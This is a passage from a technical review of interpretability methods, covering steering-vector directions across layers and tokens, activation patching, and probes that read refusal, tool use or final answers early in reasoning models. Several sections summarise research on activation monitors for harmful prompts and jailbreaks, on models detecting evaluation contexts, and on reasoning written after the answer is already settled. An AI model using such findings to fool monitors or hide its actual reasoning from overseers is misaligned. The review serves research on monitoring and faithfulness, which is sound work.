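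Different vectors at different layers can have similar effects on the output. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a steering vector at one layer at a time. Vectors at most layers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14% to between 35% and 40%. The shift that an early vector caused at each later layer soon became nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the early vector did not turn into the later ones as its effect passed through the model.

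At the final layer, however, the shifts fell into three groups, depending on whether the steering was at layers 0 to 17, layers 18 to 26 or the last layer. The first two groups were similar to each other, with cosines of at least 0.75, but the last layer's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. The last layer's vector mostly made the model more likely to begin with the word "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Arditi and colleagues left the last fifth of the layers out of their search to avoid this kind of shortcut.

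Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well, so the direction does matter within a layer. But the similar shifts at the end suggest that steering at most layers produces much the same change in different ways. These vectors were optimised for accuracy, so they show what works at each layer, not where the model represents a concept.

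### Comparing directions without mixing up their layers

Directions drift from layer to layer, so a comparison between two concepts can mislead if their directions come from different layers. In Gemma-3 4B, Nguyen and colleagues' vectors for four cues hardly aligned when each came from its own layer. When the researchers built vectors from template answers and read them all at layer 17, the average cosine between cues was 0.88. In Gemma-3 12B, the grader vector also matched the other three, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 at layer 24. Using the same layer probably explains much of the improvement, though the template answers may explain part of it.

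Researchers who want one number for the whole model should compute the cosine at each layer and then average the cosines. Averaging each concept's vectors over the layers first can give a very different result, because it preserves the components that stay the same across layers and shrinks those that change direction. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, the results of the two methods differed about eightfold.

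For example, suppose the directions for two concepts share a component of length 2, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.8 at every layer. If the shared component points in a new, perpendicular direction at each of eight layers while the separate components stay fixed, averaging each concept's vectors across layers before taking the cosine gives 0.33. If the shared component stays fixed and the separate ones change direction in the same way, the result is 0.97, even though the two concepts are equally related in both cases.

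Kocielnik and colleagues computed cosines between directions from the same layer. At every depth they tested, directions that changed how much risk the model took in games were nearly perpendicular to those that changed how it described its own risk-taking. The kinds of direction being compared explained 60% of the variation in cosine, while depth explained 4.5%. They would have missed most of this if they had compared directions from different layers.

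Measuring the persistence of a single concept requires a cross-layer cosine, and there the main problem is shared noise. One remedy is to split the texts into halves, A and B, and take the direction at one layer from half A and at the other from half B. The result will be too low, because each direction now has its own noise, but researchers can correct for that:

corrected cosine = cosine(layer 10 from A, layer 20 from B) / √(r₁₀ × r₂₀)

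Here r₁₀ is the cosine between the directions from the two halves at layer 10, and r₂₀ is the same for layer 20. If both are 0.7 and the cross-layer cosine is 0.35, the corrected value is 0.5. A corrected value near 1 would mean that the direction persists, and a lower one would show a real change. Researchers could then check whether a map fitted on other concepts predicts that change. If it does, the direction has probably changed in the same way as the others; if not, the later layers have changed it in a way specific to that concept.

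The sign of the cosine also matters. Henry and Kocielnik et al. both report absolute cosines, which count a complete reversal as perfect agreement. This is reasonable for testing whether two vectors lie on the same line, but it would have hidden the main finding on lying, that the honest and lying vectors end up pointing in nearly opposite directions.

A monitor can also use a separate direction at every layer, so the directions don't have to match. Mohammad projects the last prompt token's activation at each layer onto that layer's harm direction and finds that the projection rises steadily with depth for harmful prompts but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. Part of the rise may come from activations having larger norms in later layers. A small network then classifies the prompt from seven features of the curve, such as its slope and the layer where the rise begins. Its F1 scores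 were 2.3 to 4.1 points higher than those of earlier methods that use hidden states.

Yang and colleagues used a similar method with three directions per layer. Their classifier distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% when the instructions to lie were not in the classifier's training data.

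## How much does the choice of token change the direction?

Researchers can isolate the effect of the token by comparing directions extracted at different tokens while keeping the layer, texts and extraction method the same. Few studies do this, and most of those report how well each vector steers the model, not the angle between the vectors. Steering performance can differ greatly, even between neighbouring tokens.

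### Four template tokens and 512 concepts

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) made the largest comparison in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracting vectors for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts fall into five classes: fears of particular things, love of particular places ("topophiles"), personas, experts in particular fields, and moods.

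For each concept, they used 400 prompts asking what the model thinks of a general statement, such as "Money can't buy happiness". Half of the prompts began with a prefix that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. The comparison covers the last four of Llama 3's five post-instruction tokens, leaving out the end-of-turn marker, which Arditi and colleagues' search selected.

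Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same prompts and extraction method for all four tokens. The method, a recursive feature machine (RFM), trains a predictor to tell the two halves apart and takes the direction its predictions depend on most. They then steered every layer except the first, asked five questions per concept, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer expressed the concept. They counted the best result over several steering strengths. For the last row of the table, they chose the token at each layer by its attention to the prefix.

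| Token | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header-opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Header-closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

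Moving one token later, from the header-opening marker to the word "assistant", cut the success rate for fears from 74.5% to 9.3%. For moods, the header-opening marker was the worst of the four tokens, and the header-closing marker was nearly perfect. A researcher who tested only moods would therefore choose a token that works about one time in ten for fears.

Differences in vector length can't explain these gaps, because Davarmanesh and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. The steering strengths came from earlier work that used the header-closing marker, so if anything they should have suited that marker best. That marker still did much worse than the header-opening marker on fears and topophiles, and somewhat worse on average.

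The gaps also aren't peculiar to RFM. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other extraction methods, and in every one the header-opening marker was far better for fears and far worse for moods:

| Extraction method | Fears, header-opening | Fears, header-closing | Moods, header-opening | Moods, header-closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Logistic regression | 59.8% | 8.3% | 72.9% | 98.2% |
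| Linear regression | 33.7% | 6.9% | 51.0% | 95.9% |
| Difference-in-means | 72.5% | 5.9% | 53.9% | 97.1% |
| Principal components | 72.5% | 4.6% | 49.6% | 95.7% |

The extraction method does matter in some cases. For experts at the header-opening marker, logistic regression succeeded 38.0% of the time and difference-in-means only 9.2%. The activations there evidently contained useful information about the expert's field that the difference between the two averages mostly missed. A poor result from one method is therefore weak evidence that a token's activations lack the concept.

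Some of the failed answers suggest what the vectors captured instead of the intended concept. When the researchers steered the model towards a fear of bacteria with the vector from the header-closing marker and asked for the scariest thing in the world, it described an endless nightmare full of screams. When the vector came from tokens chosen by attention, the model named tapeworms in contaminated water. A vector for behavioural economists, taken from the line break, made the model speak as a cognitive psychologist.

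These answers have roughly the right manner but the wrong subject. Perhaps the later template tokens carry more information about the tone of the coming answer than about its topic, which would explain why mood directions extracted from them steer so well. But a few sample answers can't establish this. Directions for experts, who are defined by their topic, also worked better when extracted at the header-closing marker than at the header-opening one.

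### Choosing the token by its attention to the prefix

The attention rule starts from the idea that a token is more likely to carry the concept if it draws heavily on the words that evoke it. For each token and prompt, Davarmanesh and colleagues compute:

attention to prefix = sum of the token's attention weights on all the prefix tokens

At each layer, they find each token's highest total over the prefixed prompts, then choose the token whose highest total is largest. The chosen token can change from layer to layer, so four tokens and 32 layers give 4³² combinations. That is about 18 billion billion, too many to test.

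The rule averaged 78.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best single token and 49.3% for the header-closing marker the earlier work used. Much of this gain comes from matching the token to the class, since choosing the best of the four tokens for each class would average 73.5%. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from experts, for whom the rule raised success from 54.7% to 78.6%. The rule also helped with the other four extraction methods. With difference-in-means, for example, it raised the average from 49.4% to 74.4%.

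Attention to the prefix is still only a rough guide. A high weight means that a token draws heavily on the prefix, but not that it copies the part that matters for the concept. A token can also get information from the prefix indirectly, through the words of the statement that follow the prefix. When the researchers used each token's mean attention over the prompts instead of its maximum, success on topophiles fell from 77.9% to 52.7%. Choosing the token whose activation the prefix changed most also worked less well. They suggest that this measure picks up changes unrelated to the concept, such as the prefix shifting the position of every later token.

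A token's attention to the prefix also varies from prompt to prompt. An instruction to be afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Supervised methods usually label every prefixed prompt 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the prefix, which raised the average success rate from 78.2% to 94.8% for RFM and from 50.8% to 83.5% for linear regression. The tokens were the same, so the improvement came from using the new labels to find better directions. Attention labels may not always help, since in Llama 3.1 70B they lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, though with three times as much data they were slightly better than the simple labels.

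### A line break in place of the last word

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give a before-and-after comparison of two tokens in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They trained probes on Qwen3 4B to distinguish short-term from long-term choices. Each text consisted of a question and one of two answers, all inside the user's turn. For example, when the question was what an organisation should focus on, the short-term answer was "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and the long-term one was "Culture-building and capability development".

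At first they read the last token of the whole prompt, which was the line break after the word "assistant". They then moved to the last token of the answer text:

| | Line break | Last token of the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |
| Best probe accuracy | about 93% | 99.2% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the old vector "essentially normalized noise". The probe result seems to contradict this, because a probe trained on pure noise would be right only about half the time. But both can be true. If each class has n texts, then:

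length of the noise in a difference-in-means vector ≈ scatter × √(2 / n)

Scatter here means the typical distance of an activation from its class mean. With 300 texts in each class, the noise is about 8% of the scatter, so a scatter of 32 would produce a vector of length 2.62 from noise alone. A logistic regression probe could still find the signal, because it can give little weight to the noisiest coordinates. The comparison includes neither the scatter nor the cosine between the old and new vectors, so we can't tell how much of the old vector was noise.

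The paper's glossary defines the steering vector as a mean difference, but elsewhere the paper takes it from the probe's weights. The vectors' lengths measure how far apart the classes are only if the vectors are mean differences.

Even then, a vector more than 11 times as long needn't mean 11 times as much information about time. Unlike the line break, the last word of the answer varies between texts, so its embedding can add to the difference. The probe at that token was about 80% accurate at the first layer, which suggests that vocabulary helped. But at the best layer, a probe trained on answers without any time words was more than 95% accurate on answers that used them, so vocabulary wasn't the only source of information.

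In other prompts, the line break carried a clear signal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. At the end-of-turn marker, activations from prompts that led to the two choices overlapped heavily. They had separated by the word "assistant", and at the line break they were distinguishable even at the first layer. That is too early to reflect a finished decision, so the separation there may come from the order of the options, which strongly influenced this model's choices.

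The line break was therefore a reasonable place to read which option the model was about to choose, but a poor one for reading which kind of answer the user's text contained. In the probing prompts, the answer was already written, so the model had nothing left to choose. The right token depends on whether the researcher wants to measure what the text contains or what the model is about to choose.

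The same study reports that the direction for time horizon flips between positions in the prompt. Short horizons have strongly negative values on the first principal component at one position and positive values at another. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if the researchers fitted the components separately at each position, the flip could be an artifact of the fitting. Taking the cosine between difference-in-means vectors at the two positions, each computed as long-term minus short-term, would avoid the problem.

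### Padding and end-of-sequence tokens

Sometimes researchers read the activation from the wrong token by mistake. Models usually process texts in batches, and the software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts so that all have the same length. If the padding goes on the right, the last position holds a padding token in every text except the longest, whereas padding on the left always leaves a real token there.

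*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports averaging over the last eight prompt tokens, with padding on the left so that the average includes only real tokens. It also notes that, in a widely used software library, the code for Qwen2 and Llama models returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, while those of the other layers are unnormalised. A sweep that includes the last layer therefore compares normalised vectors with unnormalised ones.

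*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* took activations from the closing parenthesis of the selected option to avoid padding and end-of-sequence tokens. That parenthesis was the third token from the end in Gemma 3 and Llama 3 but the second from the end in Phi-3, so reusing one model's index on another can select the wrong token.

The evaluation-awareness study gives no results for the uncorrected positions, so the effect of the error is unknown. The corrected vectors were still unreliable. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC for distinguishing test prompts from real use was 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.46 at layer 17. In Phi-3 Medium, it fell to 0.22 at some layers, meaning that test prompts usually scored lower than real ones. One possible reason is that the study extracts each vector at the closing parenthesis but scores new prompts by averaging over all their tokens. A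 direction that separates the classes at one token may not separate them at others.

Indexing errors are easy to miss because they don't always ruin the results. In a causal model, a padding token to the right of the text can still receive information from it through attention, so a probe trained on that token's activations may do better than chance. The simplest check is to print the selected token for several texts of different lengths, and to repeat this for every model.

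### A weak signal or a different one

If the index is correct and a token still gives a poor vector, there are two main explanations. The token may carry the same direction as a better token but with a smaller difference between the classes, so noise makes up more of the vector. More texts would help with that, but they wouldn't help if the token carries a different direction, which is the other explanation.

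*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives an example in which the two tokens clearly carry different information. The researchers steer models on multiple-choice questions about a short scenario. After extracting a vector, they change which option stands for which meaning to test whether steering pushes the model towards the concept itself or towards the option that stood for it during extraction.

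The researchers took one vector just before the answer and another at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options. They took both from the same layer and added both just before the answer. The pre-answer vector mostly pushed the model towards the old option. Its effect on the difference in probability between the options was 0.218 for the old option and 0.017 for the concept's meaning. For the scenario-end vector, the corresponding effects were 0.004 and 0.007. The effect tied to the old option was 98.3% smaller with the scenario-end vector, on average over four models.

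Scaling the scenario-end vector to the length of the pre-answer vector did not restore the effect. This alone doesn't rule out a weak signal, since scaling a noisy vector also scales its noise. The order of the text is better evidence, because in a causal model the activation at the end of the scenario can't reflect options that come later, so it can't contain even a weak signal about which option is which.

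The vector with the larger effect isn't always the better one. The pre-answer vector in this example would have looked far better if the researchers had measured only how much steering changed the model's choices, but most of its effect had little to do with the concept.

*COSMIC* (2025) selects a refusal direction using cosine similarities between activations, and a related problem arises at the last template token. In Llama 3.1 70B, candidates from the other four post-instruction tokens scored best between layers 25 and 35, but scores for the last token rose sharply in later layers. The paper attributes this to the token's position right before the first word of the output, where an intervention can change the late activations without affecting the earlier layers that represent refusal. To avoid such false positives, the method discards last-token candidates from layers beyond the median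 layer at which the other tokens' scores peak.

It is harder to say which explanation fits the 512 concepts. The header-opening marker was best for some of the five classes but worst for moods, so it doesn't simply carry every concept more strongly. But each concept could have one direction whose strength varies by token, with fears strongest at the header-opening marker and moods at the header-closing one. Steering success can't show whether the strength or the direction changes, and Davarmanesh and colleagues report no cosines between the vectors from different tokens.

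Success rates are also a poor substitute for angles because they don't change in proportion to the angle. Suppose a vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that works best. Doubling its steering strength gives the same push along that direction as the best vector, but adds a perpendicular push 1.7 times as large. If the perpendicular push has little effect, the vector will succeed almost as often as the best one, but if it disrupts the text, a vector at the same angle may fail completely.

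### How far apart is far?

A few studies report angles between directions. Llorente-Saguer made the cleanest comparison, finding an angle of 73 degrees (a cosine of about 0.29) between two harm directions from the same layer and prompts. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of about 0.1. To judge whether these values are low, we need to know how much a direction changes when the layer and token stay fixed and something else varies.

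Sampling a different set of prompts usually changes the direction little. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled prompts in three model families. The cosine similarities stayed above 0.9, except in chat-trained versions of Qwen3 8B, where they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) used different models to extract the attributes from which it builds its steering vectors. The cosine similarities were mostly between 0.8 and 0.96.

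Changing the kind of prompt that brings out the concept has a much larger effect. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for an "evil" persona from OLMo 3 7B in three ways. The model either read a description of a character called Alex and continued a sentence about what Alex would do, continued a conversation, or continued a story. All the vectors were averages over the generated text.

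The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, and the same was true in a second model, Apertus 8B. Part of the difference between the vectors may be noise, since only texts that were coherent and evil enough counted towards a vector, and 14% of the generated conversations passed this filter, compared with 72% of the texts based on descriptions. When the researchers used a different model as the judge, the new vector for each kind of prompt had a cosine of about 0.93 or more with the old one. The choice of judge therefore mattered far less than the kind of prompt, though this is a lenient test of noise if both judges accepted many of the same texts.

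| What changed | Cosine between the directions |
|---|---|
| Sample of prompts (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*) | above 0.9, with exceptions at 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Model that judges the texts (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | about 0.93 or more |
| Model that extracts the attributes (*Attribute-Based Activation Steering*) | mostly 0.8 to 0.96 |
| Kind of prompt (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | below 0.5 |
| Last template token or maximum over tokens (Llorente-Saguer) | about 0.29 |
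| Last content token or prompt-end position (Zhao and colleagues) | about 0.1 |

Changing the token can therefore turn a direction at least as far as changing the kind of prompt, and much further than resampling the prompts usually does. The figures come from different models and concepts, so the order of the last three rows may not hold elsewhere. Two papers that study the same concept often differ in both the token and the kind of prompt, so we can't attribute a low cosine similarity between their directions to the token alone.

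Two vectors can both capture a concept even if the cosine between them is low. All three "evil" vectors made the model's text more evil, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, and they generally worked on the other kinds of prompt too. The clearest exception was the conversation vector, whose effect on stories was too small to be statistically significant. Persona vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints of OLMo's training had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they could steer the finished chat model. A cosine of 0.3 between the directions from two tokens is therefore good evidence that the directions differ, but researchers have to test what each direction does before concluding that the tokens carry different concepts.

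## Where early decisions are made and how they are located

A direction for what a model is about to do has to come from a token where the activations already encode that decision. Activations at earlier tokens may encode only what feeds into the decision, such as how harmful a request is. Once the model starts writing, its activations also reflect the words it has written. The decision to refuse seems to form at the template tokens between the request and the answer. For other decisions, and for models that reason at length before answering, researchers have to find the right position by experiment.

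### The opening words of the answer

The cheapest way to see whether a model is about to refuse is to look at the first word it would write. Arditi and colleagues list the tokens that usually open a model's refusals and add up the probabilities the model gives them at the prompt-end position:

P = sum of the probabilities of the refusal tokens

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

For Gemma 2B, the list contains a single token, "I". The score is the log-odds of P, so it is 0 when P is 0.5. Log-odds make it easier to compare probabilities near 0 or 1. A rise in P from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the score from 4.6 to 6.9, while the same rise from 0.5 lifts it by only 0.04. Computing the score takes one pass through the model, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token, for up to 512 tokens.

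The score doesn't separate "I cannot" from "I recommend". It also shows what the model is about to write, but not the prompt position or layer where the model made that decision. To find those, researchers have to change activations elsewhere and check whether the score changes.

The first few words of an answer seem to matter a lot for safety. In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions as both predicted the same harmful answers, token by token. At each token they measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were:

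difference at token t = sum over all words of p(trained) × log(p(trained) / p(base))

The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training mainly changed how answers begin. The decision itself could still be made before the model writes those tokens, at the template tokens, because a decision made there would also show up first in the opening words.

In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth study, Jennifer Xu followed up on this by looking at activations. Xu gave 800 adversarially altered harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B, which clearly refused 752 and clearly complied with 47. For each answer, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens, then scored the average by whether it lay closer to known refusals or to known harmful answers. At layer 9, the scores had an AUROC of 0.960 on held-out requests but an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall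 curve) of only 0.587. AUPRC summarises what share of the flagged answers are harmful as the threshold varies.

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from how rare harmful answers were. The test set had 14 of them and 226 refusals, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.06. Xu also reports an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 score of 0.481 at one threshold, which together imply that the detector flagged 13 of the 14 harmful answers and 27 of the refusals. Only about a third of the answers it flagged were therefore harmful. If the test set had equal numbers of harmful answers and refusals, the same error rates would make that share almost 90%. Xu attributes the low AUPRC to how scattered the harmful answers' activations were, which probably also contributed.

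An AUROC of 0.960 is weaker evidence of an early decision than it first appears, because by the eighth token a refusal usually contains words like "I can't help with that", and a classifier that saw only those words might do as well. The result shows that the outcome can be predicted from the start of the answer, but not that the model decides it there.

### Copying activations from one position to another

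Activation patching can locate information that the model actually uses. Its best-known early form is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model retrieves facts. They ran a model on a prompt such as one asking where the Space Needle is, and stored its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer gave the right city. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one stored activation, at one token and layer:

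effect of a site = probability of the right answer with the activation restored − probability with the noise alone

Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the effect is strongest. Meng and colleagues found strong effects at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The late effect is expected because the model computes its next word from that token's final activation, so any decision will seem to be located there if researchers look only at the end of the prompt. The earlier site is more informative because the model seems to retrieve the fact there, before attention carries it to the end of the prompt.

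The same method works on a model's own reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates, one of them correct. While reasoning, the model mentions several candidates before it settles on one. Just before the model named one candidate, the researchers replaced its layer-20 activation with the layer-20 activation from just before it named another.

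| Replacement activation | Next name switches to the other candidate |
|---|---|
| From just before the other candidate's name | 70.0% |
| From a random position in the same reasoning | 8.6% |
| Original activation plus noise of matched size | 0.3% |

The swap usually changed the next name but rarely the final answer, which changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers left the activations alone. If they had measured only the next word, they might have concluded that they had found where the model chooses its answer. They point out that the effect on the next name is close to inevitable, since the activation just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write it. They describe the experiment as exploratory, and did not decide in advance how small an effect on the final answer would count as none.

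### Forcing an answer partway through the reasoning

With a reasoning model, researchers can also stop the reasoning at a chosen point and make the model answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. For a piece of reasoning with n sentences, they built n + 1 inputs:

input i = question + start-of-reasoning marker + first i sentences + end-of-reasoning marker + "Therefore, the final answer is"

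Input 0 has no reasoning at all. For each input they recorded the model's answer and its confidence, meaning the probability of the likeliest first token of the answer. They then looked for the sentence with the biggest increase:

commitment boundary = the sentence i with the largest (confidence after i − confidence after i − 1)

This formula always returns a sentence, even if confidence rises steadily. The better evidence for a sudden decision is that in gpt-oss-20b, the biggest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second biggest. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Across tasks, it came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b and after 13% to 23% in gemma-4-26B.

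These figures leave out the earliest decisions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case where the model answered correctly with no reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They wanted to study reasoning that helps, so their averages don't describe reasoning in general.

They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems, adding or subtracting up to five. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. They conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little or no influence. But the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the runs with later changes kept all the earlier reasoning intact, while the runs with earlier changes had nothing after the boundary to correct the errors.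 When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text to some extent.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning at individual tokens instead of sentences. Their models navigate a grid, and the forced answer is a move up, down, left or right. They call this answer the model's "local belief" at that token and train probes to predict it. The label can change as the reasoning proceeds, which avoids labelling every token with a final choice that the model may not have reached yet.

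A correct forced answer doesn't prove that the model had the answer ready when the researchers cut it off, because the model can do some new work while it processes the added text. A model asked for the capital of France would answer correctly at every point in its reasoning, including before the first word. The test shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but the answer could still change if it continued reasoning.

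### Answers that probes can read early

Forcing an answer at every step is slow and disturbs the text. Probes avoid both problems. *Therefore I am. I Think* trained logistic regression probes to predict whether the model would call an external tool, with a separate probe for each combination of layer and position. It sampled about every fourth layer and nine positions from just before the reasoning to just after it.

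Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The scores then fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched those at its end more than 80% of the time. Reading activations a little way into the reasoning would therefore give a worse signal than reading them before it starts.

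The study suggests that reasoning introduces uncertainty. The token's role may also matter, because the token just before the reasoning is the same in every prompt, while the token 5% of the way through is a different word at a different stage of the argument each time.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also read activations just before the reasoning, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used difference-in-means to find the direction in five ordinary chat models, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The table shows how well the direction predicted the final answer across the five models.

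| Task | AUROC before any reasoning |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement contains an anachronism | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Whether a social action is acceptable | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Whether a conclusion follows from the premises | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The last task, where the answer was hardest to read in advance, is also the one where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, from 65% to 90% in Gemma 2 9B.

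Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared probes, forced answers and a second language model used to detect whether the written reasoning had indicated an answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the second model could detect an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in its answer was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

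Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on a single token's activation performed near chance, although such probes worked well for Cox and colleagues. Boppana and colleagues needed one probe that worked anywhere in the reasoning, and the answer may be clear at only a few tokens. They used a probe that applies attention pooling over all the tokens so far. This kind of probe can show that the answer is readable by a given token, but not that it is located at that token.

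### Answers and signals that appear late

Some answers can't be read from the activations early in the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tasks, including some that require a chain of small steps. In one, the model has to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Their probe transforms the activation at each reasoning token and predicts the final answer from it. The probe did no better than guessing for most of the reasoning, and its accuracy rose above 90% only after the model had counted the last digit.

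We should expect this if the model works out the answer as it writes, since every remaining digit could change the result. The models were also close to chance on this task when they had to answer without reasoning. On easier tasks, Xu, Yu and colleagues did find early signals, which they interpret as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested whether a model's activations can reveal which version of it wrote a text. They created each version by adding a different random vector to the model's activations during generation. They then ran the finished texts through the original model and trained a small network to identify the version from each token's activation.

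With 2 to 20 versions, the earliest tokens were barely better than guessing, while later tokens were nearly as accurate as a majority vote over the whole text. For Llama 3.1 8B with two versions, single tokens had an average F1 score of about 0.91 on news texts, and the majority vote scored 0.99.

The researchers fixed the vector before the first word, so the lateness here is unrelated to when the model makes a decision. The detector's only input is the text, and one or two words contain little evidence of which version produced them. Each further word adds some, and attention lets later tokens draw on all of it. The first eight tokens worked well for refusal, which is usually obvious from the opening words, but they would be a poor choice here because a slight difference in style takes longer to show.

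### Whether a readable answer is a decided one

All the early results depend on the assumption that if a probe can predict the outcome at some point, the model has decided by that point. But the probe might be using a property of the question that happens to predict the outcome.

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that activations from before the first generated token predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed. A probe could do this by recognising hard questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its samples by difficulty and still found a signal within the first few reasoning tokens, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But even a probe that predicted success perfectly wouldn't identify which answer the model will give.

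In the tool-calling study, the prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes the list is empty. A probe could predict many of the model's choices by detecting only that no suitable tool is available. The model may well choose on that basis, but the probe would make the same prediction whether or not the model had already chosen.

Cox and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Gemma 2 2B was right about anachronisms only 77% of the time, so a perfect detector of anachronisms would predict the model's own answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.77. The direction reached 0.997, so it must also have captured whatever led the model to its wrong answers. Han, Kim and Jeon report a similar result for Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, their probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. These probes were picking up the model's own leaning,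 which is closer to a decision than the topic or the truth is.

Inside the reasoning, the probe may instead be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon measured how accurately a probe could predict Qwen3.5-4B's final answer near the point where the model's conclusion first states that answer. Chance accuracy is about 18%.

| Position | Probe accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18% |
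| 4 tokens before | 39% |
| 1 token before | 86% |
| 2 tokens after | 39% |

This looks like a decision forming, but it could also be the model preparing to write a name. To distinguish the two, the probes were applied to the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. There they identified the upcoming name 97% of the time, against 23% by chance, but the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. A direction for "the answer" extracted from the token before the conclusion might therefore mostly represent the next word.

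The result doesn't hold everywhere. Han, Kim and Jeon tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with probes that used attention pooling over all the reasoning so far. These probes beat the best constant guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer, but by only 23 for the next option the model would mention. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments differ in model, task, token positions and type of probe, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. A researcher who reads an answer from the middle of a model's reasoning should still test how well the same token predicts the next option.

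A model can also strongly favour one answer and then switch to another. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe's confidence in the answer correct for Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, where an answer can become readable at an intermediate step while later steps still affect whether the model keeps it.

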